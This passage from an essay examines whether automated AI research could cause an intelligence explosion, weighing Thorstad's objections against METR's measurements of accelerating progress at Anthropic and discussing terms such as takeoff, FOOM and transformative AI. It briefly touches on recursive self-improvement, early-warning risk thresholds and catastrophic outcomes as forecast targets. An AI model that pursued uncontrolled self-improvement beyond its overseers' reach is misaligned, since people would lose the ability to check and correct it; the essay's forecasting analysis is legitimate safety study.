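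Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether the returns to software research, r, are greater or less than one. Here r is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research, each new doubling in quality needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but the researchers are twice as productive, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. If r is exactly 1, the doublings come at a steady pace. The AI 2027 forecast used values of 1.56 and 2.77, so each doubling took 78% or 64% as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, and there is no explosion unless something else is growing too.

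People who forecast an explosion don't all assume that each doubling will come faster than the last. In the median run of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, improvements in research taste alone made each doubling take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings got faster in only 38% of the runs. Thorstad and the forecasters mostly agreed on that narrow point, though the forecasters' model also included companies adding computing power.

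Thorstad's fourth reason depends on the choice of scale. Elo ratings in chess are logarithmic, so a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points as that opponent, and a player rated 800 above about a hundred times as many. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. This doesn't prove that intelligence is growing exponentially, since nobody has shown that the odds are the better measure. Thorstad could fairly say that his opponents have yet to provide a scale for intelligence. He does say that if intelligence grew in line with hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

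The evidence from METR is mainly relevant to his first two reasons, harder ideas and bottlenecks. Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress within twelve months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

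Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, also report METR's warning that the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier ones. Thorstad could call the speed-up local evidence, like the example of Turing, since it covers one company for one year. He never denied that growth could accelerate for a while, but he put the burden of proof on believers, and they now have a measurement where Chalmers had an anecdote. This measurement makes a burst of rapid progress considerably more likely. It gives almost no evidence about whether growth could continue through a thousandfold increase in intelligence, but the Superhuman AI Researcher doesn't require one because it only has to match a staff of the best human researchers.

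### What the narrower terms leave out

AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, notes that people have used "singularity" inconsistently and that alignment researchers no longer use the term much. To avoid the confusion, they speak instead of an intelligence explosion, or of takeoffs that are fast or slow, continuous or discontinuous. These terms separate questions that "singularity" combines. Paul Christiano, for example, has predicted a slow takeoff and also thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. The two views are compatible because growth can begin gradually and still become extremely fast.

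The new words are also imprecise. AISafety.info describes their meanings as overlapping and sometimes changing, and "FOOM", roughly a synonym for a hard takeoff, adds little precision. The words also don't always identify a moment that can be dated. Mowshowitz points out that recursive self-improvement won't start at an exact time, though he still finds it useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun. He also lists different things a forecast might be predicting, including a particular ability, an effect on the physical world, the point of no return, and everybody's death.

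AI can also reach a narrow milestone without bringing the change that made people care about it. By 2018, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models were beating humans on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks. More recently, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. An early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives, so crossing it doesn't mean that a singularity has occurred.

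The transformation could also come without the milestone. Yudkowsky now thinks human engineers may use ordinary means to make AI capable enough to change everything before it improves itself. Someone watching only for the automation of AI research would miss this. In a less dramatic case, companies could replace most of their office workers with systems that still needed human researchers to improve them.

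In her 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra defined "transformative AI" as AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution, and gave 2050 as her median estimate for its arrival. AI could not meet that definition without transforming the world, but a judge would have to wait for the impact to confirm it. Someone applying the same standard to steam engines in 1780 would have had to wait most of a lifetime.
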